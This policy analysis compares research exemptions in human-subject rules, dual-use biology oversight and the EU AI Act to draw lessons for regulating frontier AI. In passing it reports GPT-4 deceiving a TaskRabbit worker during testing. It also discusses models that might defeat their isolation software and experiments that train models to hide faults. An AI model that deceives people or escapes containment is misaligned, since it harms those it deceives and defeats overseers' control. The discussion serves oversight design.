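In patent law, a wide research exemption can serve safety. According to Inside Higher Ed, Pioneer Hi-Bred and Dow AgroSciences blocked research on a gene they had patented for engineering sunflowers, after an Ohio State University researcher discovered that it might spread to wild sunflowers and make them weedier. An exemption for research on the gene would have let outside scientists keep investigating the risk against the owners' wishes. An equally wide exemption from AI safety duties would free the developer from having to contain or report a dangerous model, without giving outside scientists any right to examine it.

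## Human-subject review and the reuse of research data

In patent law, a scientist or company gains by persuading a court that its work is research. Under American rules on experiments with people, research instead brings duties that ordinary practice does not. A doctor who thinks an unusual drug will help a patient can usually prescribe it if the patient agrees. If the same doctor uses federal money to give the drug to half of a group of patients and compare the results, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must normally approve the plan before the first patient takes part.

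### The boundary in the Belmont Report

In 1974, two years after newspapers exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study, Congress created a national commission on human experiments. The Tuskegee researchers had observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men in the rural South and withheld effective treatment to avoid interrupting the study. Congress asked the commission, among other things, where medical research ends and routine practice begins.

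The commission answered in *The Belmont Report* (1979), which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes. The report defines practice as interventions "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client", with a reasonable expectation of success. It defines research as testing a hypothesis and drawing conclusions to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", meaning knowledge that applies beyond the people in the study. A treatment is not research just because it is new, but the commission wanted doctors to study radically new procedures formally and early.

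Many activities are both research and care. A trial of a promising cancer drug, for example, may help the patients in it and also produce general knowledge. The commission's rule was that any element of research requires review. The "sole purpose" wording in the EU's AI Act has a similar effect, since a developer can lose the exemption if its work has a second purpose. But the incentives are opposite, because a developer in Europe gains by describing its work as research, while an American hospital avoids committee review by describing its work as care.

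Beauchamp, a philosopher, helped to draft the report. Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, later called its approach a "segregation model" because it treats research and practice as mutually exclusive categories. That model is hard to apply to a hospital that changes a procedure for everyone, watches the results and adjusts, or to a software company, which may alter its product every day and measure what happens.

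### What the Common Rule covers

The commission's ideas became binding through the Common Rule, a regulation that federal agencies adopted in 1991 and revised in 2017. It applies only to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It therefore usually does not cover a company that pays for its own experiments, though the FDA has separate human-subject rules for testing products such as drugs and medical devices.

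HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research in section 102 as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", so whether an activity counts as research depends on its purpose. An engineer who compares two versions of a web page to learn how people make choices is doing research, but one who only wants to see which version sells more shoes can say that the results concern only that page. The section also excludes some activities, including journalism, public health surveillance and authorised national security operations.

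A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates. Intervention includes manipulating a person's surroundings for research, so an investigator can intervene without touching or meeting the subject.

Because of the word "about", the Common Rule's definition of a human subject leaves out people whom an experiment affects but does not study. The TaskRabbit worker whom GPT-4 deceived would probably not have counted as a subject even if the rule had applied, because the testers wanted information about the model. An IRB might have disagreed, since the testers also recorded how he responded. But the rule offers little help to someone whose computer a model attacks during a test, because nobody is studying that person.

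Research that needs review under the rule cannot begin until an IRB has approved it, so the board can reject a plan or require changes before anyone is exposed to risk. The board must check that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. It can also stop a study later if it causes unexpected serious harm.

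Under the rule, an IRB also should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it weighs. A board reviewing interviews for an AI project could ask whether a leak would embarrass the people interviewed, but should not ask whether the finished model might help someone manipulate millions of others.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week. It left out a share of friends' posts containing positive words for some users and negative words for others, then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014). People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words and slightly more negative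 ones.

Facebook's experiment looks like human-subject research under the Common Rule's definitions. The researchers changed people's surroundings to test a general claim about emotion, then published the results in a scientific journal. But Facebook, as a private company paying for its own study, had no duty to follow the rule.

Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had an IRB, but it decided that no review was necessary because Facebook had conducted the experiment independently and Hancock had access only to the results, not to data that identified individuals. In an expression of concern about the paper, the journal's editor gave a similar account, adding that Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. No IRB reviewed the experiment, because the rule did not cover Facebook, which carried out the intervention, and Cornell, which was covered, held that its own part involved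 no human subjects.

The paper argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy. Accepting general terms of service is very different from the consent the Common Rule normally requires, for which researchers must explain the study, its foreseeable risks and the right to withdraw. Kashmir Hill of Forbes found that Facebook had added "research" to the policy's list of uses only in May 2012, four months after the experiment.

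If Facebook had kept the results to itself and used them to improve the feed, few outsiders would have known there was anything to object to. Companies can avoid human-subject review without hiding anything from a regulator by paying for the work themselves, describing it as product improvement, and giving academic partners only the results. State law may sometimes close this gap. Maryland, for example, applies the federal protections to human-subject research in the state regardless of who pays for it.

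### The Reddit experiment

The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit went before an ethics committee. To learn how persuasive language models are, the university's researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from late 2024 until early 2025 on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor, or by a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to guess the user's age, gender and politics from earlier posts. Their instructions to that model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

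The faculty's ethics committee had considered the project in April 2024. According to the university, the committee warned that the study was exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to obey the forum's rules, which prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The advice was not binding, and the researchers posted the comments without disclosure and told the moderators only afterwards. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and the researchers decided not to publish after widespread protests.

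The Common Rule did not govern this Swiss study, but it shows how an American board would have approached the deception. The rule exempts some brief, harmless experiments on adults from review, but experiments that deceive their subjects are exempt only if the subjects agreed beforehand that they might be misled. The forum's users had not agreed to this.

OpenAI had also measured persuasion using the same forum, but in a closed setting. Its models wrote replies to existing posts, and human raters compared them with replies that people had written. Both projects measured how persuasive a model could be, so a test based on purpose would put them in the same category, yet only the Zurich team argued with people who thought they were talking to a human. A marketing firm running the same fake accounts would have had no ethics committee to consult and little reason to tell the moderators afterwards.

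### Why people object to experiments

Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, for its own reasons, when it ran the study, and most users put up with that. Perhaps the experiment itself angered them.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues tested this idea in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019). They ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants, on subjects from health care to the design of self-driving cars. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce infections from badly inserted catheters. Some participants read that the director prints the safety steps on every doctor's badge, and others that the director hangs posters of the same steps in every room. A third group read that the director assigns patients at random to one method or the other and then adopts whichever works better. Participants rated the decision from very inappropriate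 to very appropriate.

People often rated a comparison of two policies as less appropriate than either policy alone, even when they had no reason to think one policy better. Education and scientific literacy made no difference. Some participants seemed to believe that experts should already know what works, or that people must consent to a policy imposed on half a group but not to one imposed on everyone. None of these explanations accounted for the whole effect.

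Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn offered a statistical objection. Suppose Anna rates badges 5 and posters 2, Ben rates badges 2 and posters 5, and each judges an experiment comparing them by the option they like less. Both policies average 3.5, but the experiment averages 2, even though neither person objects to experiments. In general, the average of each person's lower rating cannot exceed the lower of the two policies' averages, and it is often well below it.

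Settling the matter requires asking each person about all three options. In 2020, Heck and colleagues did this in five studies with 1,955 participants and found that people often disapproved of an experiment even though they approved of both policies in it. The statistical objection probably explains some of the original gap, but not all of it.

These were reactions to short written scenarios, and they do not show that reviewing experiments is a mistake. A comparison can carry risks that neither policy would carry alone, and subjects may reasonably want to know that they are in one. But the results suggest that rules based on public discomfort with experiments could discourage learning. If a developer needed approval to compare two versions of a model on a small group of users, but not to give an untested version to all of them, it would have a reason to skip the comparison. A safety rule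 should place at least as many duties on releasing the untested version as on running the comparison.

### Reusing data

Much research on people now uses existing information. Secondary use means using data or samples for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. Under the Common Rule, the duties of an investigator who reuses data or samples depend mainly on whether the investigator can identify the people they came from.

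Information is identifiable if the investigator knows the person's identity or can readily work it out. If a hospital replaces the names in a file with codes and keeps the key to itself, the file may not be identifiable to the laboratory that receives it. If it is not, and the laboratory does not interact with the patients, the laboratory has no human subjects and needs no IRB review.

Research on identifiable data may still be exempt under section 104(d)(4). The exemption covers publicly available information. It also covers an investigator who looks at identifiable records but writes down only data that do not readily reveal who the subjects are, and who does not contact or re-identify them. The exemption extends to certain uses of health information under federal privacy rules, and to some research by or for federal agencies on the government's own data.

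Outside these exemptions, the investigator generally needs either fresh consent for the new study or an IRB waiver. Among other conditions for a waiver, the research must pose no more than minimal risk, and it must not be practicable to do the research without the waiver.

The 2017 revision added another route, broad consent. Researchers can ask people in advance to allow future studies of their identifiable data, possibly for an indefinite period. They must describe in general terms the kinds of research that might follow and the kinds of institutions that might do it. Unless researchers plan to give participants details of each later study, they must warn participants that they will not be told those details and might have refused some of the studies. An IRB then gives each later study only a limited review, checking that it falls within the consent and that the data are adequately protected.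 If someone refuses broad consent, an IRB cannot waive consent for the use of that person's identifiable data.

That refusal is weaker than it appears, because the ban on waivers does not cover data without identifiers. The ordinary consent form must tell people either that researchers might remove identifiers from their data and reuse it without asking again, or that they will not. Researchers who may want to reuse the data will naturally choose the first statement.

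All this depends on de-identified data remaining de-identified. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) notes that AI is making it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous data. The rule requires agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years. The paper also suggests that policymakers consider whether current protections are sufficient when researchers use identifiable data to develop AI, and whether the rule should apply to such work at all.

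### One dataset, from interview to product

Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant interviews 2,000 volunteers about depression. The transcripts eventually help to train a company's chatbot.

| What happens | Who does it | Does the Common Rule require review? |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews the volunteers and keeps transcripts with names | University laboratory | Yes, with informed consent |
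| Uses the named transcripts for a new study | Another federally funded team | Yes, but only a limited review with broad consent, and none if an exemption applies |
| Studies copies without names | A second university | No, if its researchers cannot readily identify anyone |
| Trains a chatbot on those copies | A company using its own money | No |
| Uses AI to work out who the volunteers were | The company | No, though a federally funded team would need review |
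| Compares two versions of the chatbot on customers | The company | Normally no, but FDA rules may apply if it is a medical device |

Review is strictest at the start, when the laboratory has a few thousand transcripts and a modest plan. It ends when the names are removed, before anyone has decided to build a product. The rule does not cover the company, because the company cannot readily identify the volunteers and has no federal funding. Even if it did identify them, its lack of federal funding would still keep it outside the rule. Privacy laws or the university's contract might restrict the company, but the original IRB has no authority over its chatbot.

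The volunteers may have known little about this. Their consent form might have warned them about "future research studies", but the rule did not require it to mention a commercial chatbot. The rule requires researchers, where appropriate, to tell subjects that others may profit from their blood or tissue samples, but it has no such requirement for their words.

### A photograph in a research dataset

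German courts have been considering a dataset that moved from research into commercial AI. LAION, a nonprofit, compiled 5.85 billion links to online images, each with a description. The company Stability AI used parts of the collection to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. A photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION in Hamburg for copying one of his pictures.

According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of the court's notice, LAION took web addresses and image descriptions from an existing American dataset, downloaded the images, and used software to check whether each description matched its image. It discarded poor matches and published the links and descriptions of the rest, but not the images. The dispute concerns the copy of Kneschke's photograph that LAION made during this check in 2021.

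German law has two relevant copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find information such as patterns. Section 44b allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose, unless the owner has reserved that right. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. Section 60d allows research organisations to copy works for scientific research if they meet conditions such as pursuing non-commercial purposes.

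The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024. According to Pesch's *The case of LAION* (2025), the court held that creating a dataset to give away is non-commercial, even if third parties use it commercially. The appeal court reached the same result in December 2025 and applied both exceptions. The picture agency's website had prohibited bots in ordinary language, but Kneschke had not shown that this prohibition was machine-readable in 2021.

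The appeal court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), explains that building the dataset was itself applied research under the research exception, because it was a methodical and verifiable step towards later knowledge. It did not matter that commercial developers were free to use the results, since no private company had a decisive influence over LAION. The court did not examine who would benefit most from the research.

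Kneschke took the case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that his lawyer denied that checking one picture against one description was data mining, while LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example. The presiding judge said the case concerned only the making of the dataset, whether or not anyone later trained AI on it. He also raised the possibility of referring questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the decision.

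The research exception that covers LAION's copying does not extend to copies made by later users. The dataset contains only links, so a company that wants to train on the photographs must download them again, and each download is a new copy that needs its own legal basis. A commercial company could not normally rely on section 60d, but it might rely on section 44b unless the owner has by then added a machine-readable reservation. The company still benefits from LAION's sorting and checking, which account for much of the dataset's usefulness.

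Companies may not often need the research exception. Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the EU's Court of Justice, considered AI training in a dispute between a Hungarian publisher and Google. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he found the questions about training inadmissible, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, but he addressed them anyway. As KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) explains, he concluded that the EU's general exception for data mining usually covers training, as long as the developer has lawful access to the works. The court often follows such opinions but does not have to.

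A model, like a dataset, can easily be put to a new use. A safety team might train a model for an experiment, and six months later a product team might use the same weights to write software. A law that classified the model only when it was trained would still label it research. Copyright law avoids part of this problem by requiring a legal basis for each new copy. An AI law could similarly require developers to reassess their duties whenever they give a model a new use, new access or new users. Those duties would have to apply to privately funded companies and to work that nobody calls research, or developers could escape them the way Facebook escaped review.

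## Oversight of dual-use biology, which starts at the experiment

Rules on dangerous biology cover dual-use research, whose results or products could cause serious harm as well as good. Unlike human-subject rules, which protect the people scientists study, these rules mainly protect people outside the study, since a germ that escapes from a laboratory can infect them. In the United States, the planned experiment usually triggers oversight, so a scientist may need permission years before there is a product, or even when nobody intends to make one.

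### Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared accidentally giving a common bacterium a dangerous gene, and in 1974 prominent researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the work. They recommended matching containment to the estimated risk of each type of experiment, and postponing a few types.

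The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. The current version sorts experiments by risk. The most sensitive experiments need approval from both NIH and a biosafety committee at the scientist's institution. Many others need only the committee's approval before they start. Scientists can begin some lower-risk work as soon as they notify the committee, and the lowest-risk work is exempt.

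Laboratories operate at one of four biosafety levels, with level 4 for the deadliest agents. The duty to report accidents becomes stricter at higher levels, regardless of whether the scientist hopes to publish a paper or sell a drug. Institutions normally have thirty days to report a significant accident, according to NIH (2026), but they must immediately report an overt exposure at level 2 and even a possible exposure at levels 3 and 4.

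### The bird flu papers

The Asilomar scientists worried mostly about accidents. In 2011, two papers on H5N1 bird flu raised the danger that somebody might misuse published results. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two research teams had altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human infection.

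US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity what the journals *Science* and *Nature* should do with the papers. The board had no power to stop publication. It first recommended removing details that could help someone misuse the work, but in March 2012 it supported publishing revised versions in full, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

The altered viruses already existed by then. The United States had no general policy on research that might create a virus capable of causing a pandemic (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In January 2012, 39 researchers, including those who had led the virus studies, agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

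Supporters of these experiments argue that they help scientists understand how viruses evolve and so develop better treatments and surveillance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). "Gain of function" means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, but in public debate it usually means making a germ more dangerous. In 2014, one group of scientists called for curtailing work that creates potential pandemic pathogens until somebody had objectively assessed the risks and benefits. A second group, which included the lead researchers on both H5N1 papers, replied that scientists could do the work safely, and that its risks and benefits are hard to assess because results are often unexpected.

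### Lists of agents and levels of review

The government's first general policy, issued in March 2012, covered a federally funded project if the work involved any of 15 agents or toxins and scientists could reasonably anticipate any of seven effects, such as making the agent more transmissible. The funding agency then decided whether others could directly misapply the results to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. If so, the agency weighed the risks and benefits, reviewed a plan to reduce the risks, and could refuse to fund the project. A companion policy in September 2014 told universities and other institutions how to oversee the same work.

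A list of agents is easy to apply, because biologists normally know which organism they are working with. But it can miss a dangerous organism that somebody makes from a harmless one. The 2012 policy also held research that could start a pandemic to the same standard as research with much less serious risks.

In 2013, HHS added a higher level of review for experiments that might make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. Both the agency that wanted to fund the work and the department had to confirm that a project met seven criteria. Epstein considers the first criterion, that the virus could arise through natural evolution, the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. Studying a virus that would never otherwise exist does little to prepare for a natural outbreak, and it makes the laboratory the most likely source of an outbreak.

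After federal laboratories reported several accidents in 2014, including shipments of live anthrax, the White House paused funding for another group of experiments, those that scientists could expect to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agency heads could waive the pause for work urgently necessary for public health or national security. HHS ended its own pause in December 2017 by adopting a new review framework.

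The 2017 framework replaced the list of agents with a description of the dangerous result. HHS had to review a project if scientists could reasonably anticipate creating a pathogen that was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, whatever organism they started with. The framework exempted surveillance and vaccine development. The advisory board later concluded that the need for review should not depend on a project's purpose, and the White House removed the exemption from its next policy, in 2024.

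### Four projects in seven years

HHS reviewed four projects under the 2017 framework. It approved two in 2018 after changes to reduce their risks and increase their benefits. It funded only the less dangerous part of the third project, submitted in 2019, and rejected the fourth in 2024. The small number of reviews surprised people who had helped write the policy.

It is also hard to reconcile with a survey of biosafety professionals by Gillum and colleagues, in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might generate such pathogens. Some may have worked at the same institution, but Epstein estimates that the answers represent many tens of institutions. Either respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant research never reached HHS. Both are plausible, because a project reached HHS only if the researchers or their funder recognised in advance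 that it might produce something dangerous.

A grant for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology shows how much depended on that first judgement. NIH decided that neither the funding pause nor the 2017 framework covered the grant, but it required the researchers to stop and report the result if any altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original strain. NIH has since stated that the project's viruses were too genetically different from the COVID-19 virus to have produced it.

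At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, then head of NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Both could be right, because Paul used the term to mean research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it to mean research that required departmental review.

Other critics found the system too secretive or too broad. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, a 2020 commentary, criticises HHS for approving experiments without telling the public or describing how it reached its decisions. *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, a 2023 response to the advisory board's proposals for a wider trigger, warns that unless the government clearly defines which experiments need review, unnecessary reviews will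 obstruct important research and leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

### The 2024 policy and its replacement

In May 2024, the White House merged the separate policies on dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The new policy defined a dangerous result as "reasonably anticipated" if experts considered it more than a remote technical possibility, even if they were not confident it would occur. Under NIH's plan for applying the policy, researchers would first decide whether it covered their work. They would then assess the risks with a committee at their institution and get NIH's approval for their plan to reduce them.

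The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which gave its science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function". The deadline passed without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

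The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more transmissible and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban can apply to any biological agent. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes it as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

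Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must certify in writing whether a project might fall under the ban. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps assess the risks. An independent federal board must then check that the project would not become banned research and recommend it before an agency can fund it. The board should normally answer within 90 days. It can also audit up to a quarter of the certifications in which scientists judged that the policy did not cover their work. If the government uses this power, it will probably catch some projects that the 2017 framework may have missed.

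The policy also covers research that unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of the banned kind. The scientist must stop immediately and tell the institution and the funder within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such research can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter oversight, said that the wording could prove both too loose and too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The Chinese news site also reported that agencies had paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said that the government should invest in safer facilities and training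 instead of risking a ban on research that helps prevent and treat disease.

Under the policy, agencies had until mid-October 2026 to create the federal board and until mid-November to publish guidance. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. Projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until the agency's own requirements are ready, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

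### The funding hook

All of these policies work by attaching duties to government funding. The executive branch can do this without a new law for each policy, but only Congress can restrict what private organisations do with their own money. A company that takes no federal funds can therefore run an experiment that the government refuses to fund at a university. A separate statute on "select agents" does bind private laboratories, whoever funds them. It regulates particular dangerous agents and toxins and requires approval for certain experiments with them.

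Funding conditions can apply to a whole institution instead of a single project. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing its old guidelines with a policy on all laboratory research involving biological hazards. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would cover privately funded experiments at any institution that receives any NIH money. The July policy on dangerous research goes less far. Institutions with federal life-science funding must check all their research and report privately funded dangerous research once a year. Institutions without such funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and are warned that refusing may affect later applications.

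Epstein suggests using the select agent statute to close the gap. Officials could add enhanced pathogens to the list by describing their properties, since nobody can name an organism that does not yet exist. But courts might find such a description too vague for scientists to know what the law forbids. The alternative is a new statute, and the July policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require one. A federal working group will study the options for privately funded work.

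The government has also tried regulating through suppliers. A White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from certified companies, which must screen every order above a short length and verify their customers. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. It wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) adds that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

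Oversight tied to research funding would work poorly for frontier AI. The companies that train the most capable models rely largely on private capital, so a condition on research grants would mainly affect universities. Conditions on government contracts might give officials more influence, but a company could avoid the conditions by declining the contract.

### Europe's three steps for modified organisms

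EU law on genetically modified organisms applies regardless of who funds the work. It sets different duties as an organism moves from the laboratory to a field trial and then to the market. Directive 2009/41, on modified micro-organisms, covers the laboratory stage. Directive 2001/18, on releasing modified organisms into the environment, covers field trials and marketing.

| Step | Example | What the law requires first | Nearest equivalent for an AI model |
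|---|---|---|---|
| Contained use | Growing modified bacteria in a laboratory | A risk assessment and notice to the national authority before the first use of the premises, plus written consent for the two highest of four risk classes | Training or testing on isolated computers |
| Deliberate release for trials | Planting modified maize in a test field | Consent from the national authority, based on an environmental risk assessment | A test or internal use in which the model can reach outside people or systems |
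| Placing on the market | Supplying modified seed | Consent that applies across the EU, with monitoring afterwards | External release |

The directive on releases follows a "step by step" principle. A developer may reduce containment and increase the scale only if the results of earlier steps indicate that the next one is safe. Supplying an organism, even free of charge, counts as placing it on the market unless it goes to another laboratory for contained use. An AI law could similarly distinguish between giving outside testers a model in an isolated environment and giving it to the public.

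A field trial is research, but it needs consent because the organism is no longer behind barriers. A professor and a seed company planting the same maize face the same requirement. ARC's TaskRabbit test resembled a field trial because GPT-4 dealt with a real worker, and a rule based on the European steps would have required the testers to get permission first.

These steps can be a heavy burden. As of 2025, European farmers grew only one genetically modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, partly because of these steps and partly because of political opposition. Legislators could instead require only a record for low-risk steps, as the contained-use directive largely does for its lowest risk class once the authority has been told about the premises.

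### What an AI law could borrow

The most useful idea for AI is probably to base a developer's duties on how well the model is contained. A developer running a model on an isolated machine might only have to secure its weights and keep records, then take on stricter duties once the model could reach the internet.

Containing a model is different from containing a virus, though. A model that can break into computer networks may also be able to defeat the software meant to isolate it, and anyone who gains access to the weights can copy them perfectly. Biosafety levels are also based on decades of experience with laboratory infections. AI regulators would need to test whether a system was isolated instead of assuming that a particular set of barriers worked.

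Review before work starts could also be applied to AI, but timing would be hard. The new American biology board has a 90-day target, while Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos Preview before internal use took 24 hours. A regulator could approve a developer's facilities and procedures once, as European authorities do with laboratories, and require separate consent only for the riskiest activities.

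The "No Blue Sky" principle might help reviewers judge experiments on models that researchers deliberately make dangerous. Training a model to hide a fault is easier to justify if ordinary training could plausibly produce the same fault. If it could not, the experiment adds a danger without teaching much about the models people are likely to build.

American biology policy offers little guidance on AI training. The July 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including the development of models that could design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy's main controls begin when someone proposes to make such an agent in a laboratory.

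Regulators also have no agreed list of dangerous AI experiments. Biologists disagree about the details of their lists, but they know which diseases have killed people and which changes would make a biological agent more dangerous. Harmless and dangerous AI models may share training methods and much of their training data. Some proposals use capability thresholds instead of a list, but a developer can measure a model's capabilities only once there is a model to test.

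This makes it harder to decide what a developer should "reasonably anticipate". A developer starting pretraining has no single property to watch, unlike a virologist who is trying to make a virus more transmissible. Some abilities are also hard to predict, as OpenAI found with GPT-4, and new tools or further training can add abilities after a reviewer has approved the original plan.

Some biologists similarly objected to their own rules, arguing that nobody can know an experiment's result in advance. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether it should have started. One possible compromise is the condition on the Wuhan grant, which let the work begin but specified a result that would stop it. AI developers could adopt a similar condition fairly easily, because they already save checkpoints during training. They could test each checkpoint on isolated computers,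 and pause and report if it exceeded a limit they had agreed with a regulator before the run began.

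## The research exemption in the EU AI Act

Unlike American biology policy, which starts from the planned experiment, the EU's AI Act grew out of product safety law, in which most duties begin when a company supplies something to other people. The Act's drafters then added several exemptions for research. Together, these rules determine whether the Act covers a frontier model that only its developer uses, but none of them clearly answers the question, and lawyers disagree about how they interact.

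### Systems, models and the market

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A system is something people can operate, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. It combines one or more models with an interface, other software and often tools for acting on other computers. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many systems.

The distinction between models and systems matters because the duties most relevant to frontier AI apply to models. Companies that supply the most capable models ("models with systemic risk" in the Act) must assess and reduce severe risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The strictest rules for systems cover high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. A company with an ordinary internal coding assistant might have to do little more than help its staff understand AI.

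Article 2(1), as currently worded (European Union, *Article 2 Scope*), applies the Act to "providers" that place an AI system on the EU market or put it into service there, wherever they are based. For general-purpose models, it lists only placing on the market. The Act also covers "deployers" in the EU, meaning organisations that use AI systems. Providers and deployers outside the EU are covered if somebody uses their system's output in the EU.

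Under Article 3(9), "placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time. Article 3(10) defines "making available" as supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service", defined in Article 3(11), applies only to systems and means supplying one for first use for its intended purpose, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union". The Act has no matching phrase for a company's own use of a model.

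### Three exemptions for research

Article 2(6) exempts an AI system or model, along with its output, from the entire Act if scientific research and development was the "sole purpose" both of building it and of putting it into service. The exemption has no time limit, and both companies and universities can use it.

The exemption in Article 2(8) applies to activities rather than to models themselves. It covers "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Commercial development qualifies until then, but testing in real-world conditions does not.

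The third exemption is in Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model. The definition excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before their providers place them on the market.

Recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law, explain the purpose of its articles. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the product reaches the market or enters service. It adds that any other AI system remains subject to the Act even when used for research, so the Act still covers a commercial chatbot that a drug company uses to analyse its experiments.

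Recital 109 seems broader than Article 2(6). It would exempt people who "develop or use" models for scientific research from the duties on model providers, while the article requires both development and use to be for science. Pistillo (2026) argues in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that the article prevails, because the EU's Court of Justice does not let a recital depart from the provisions it introduces.

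ARC's TaskRabbit test would probably not have qualified for the exemption in Article 2(8), since GPT-4 dealt with a real worker on a live website. That alone would not have created a duty under the Act, which applies only to those whom Article 2(1) covers, and OpenAI had not released GPT-4 when ARC ran the test. The Act's detailed conditions for real-world tests concern high-risk systems, so a similar test in Europe might have needed neither an exemption nor permission under the Act.

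### Own use as a way into the Act

Pistillo, who also worked on *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argues that the Act usually covers internal use. A provider can be any organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. Putting a system into service means supplying it for use. The Act does not define "supply", but other EU product laws use the word to mean making something available, which a company can do for its own staff. The definition of an AI system does not depend on who uses it. The provider also decides a system's intended purpose, which can be internal. On this reading, a developer that gives its staff in the EU a new coding system has put that system into service.

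This part of the argument is fairly strong, because the phrase "for own use" would have little point if the Act covered only what companies supply to others. But the phrase brings only the system under the Act, not the model.

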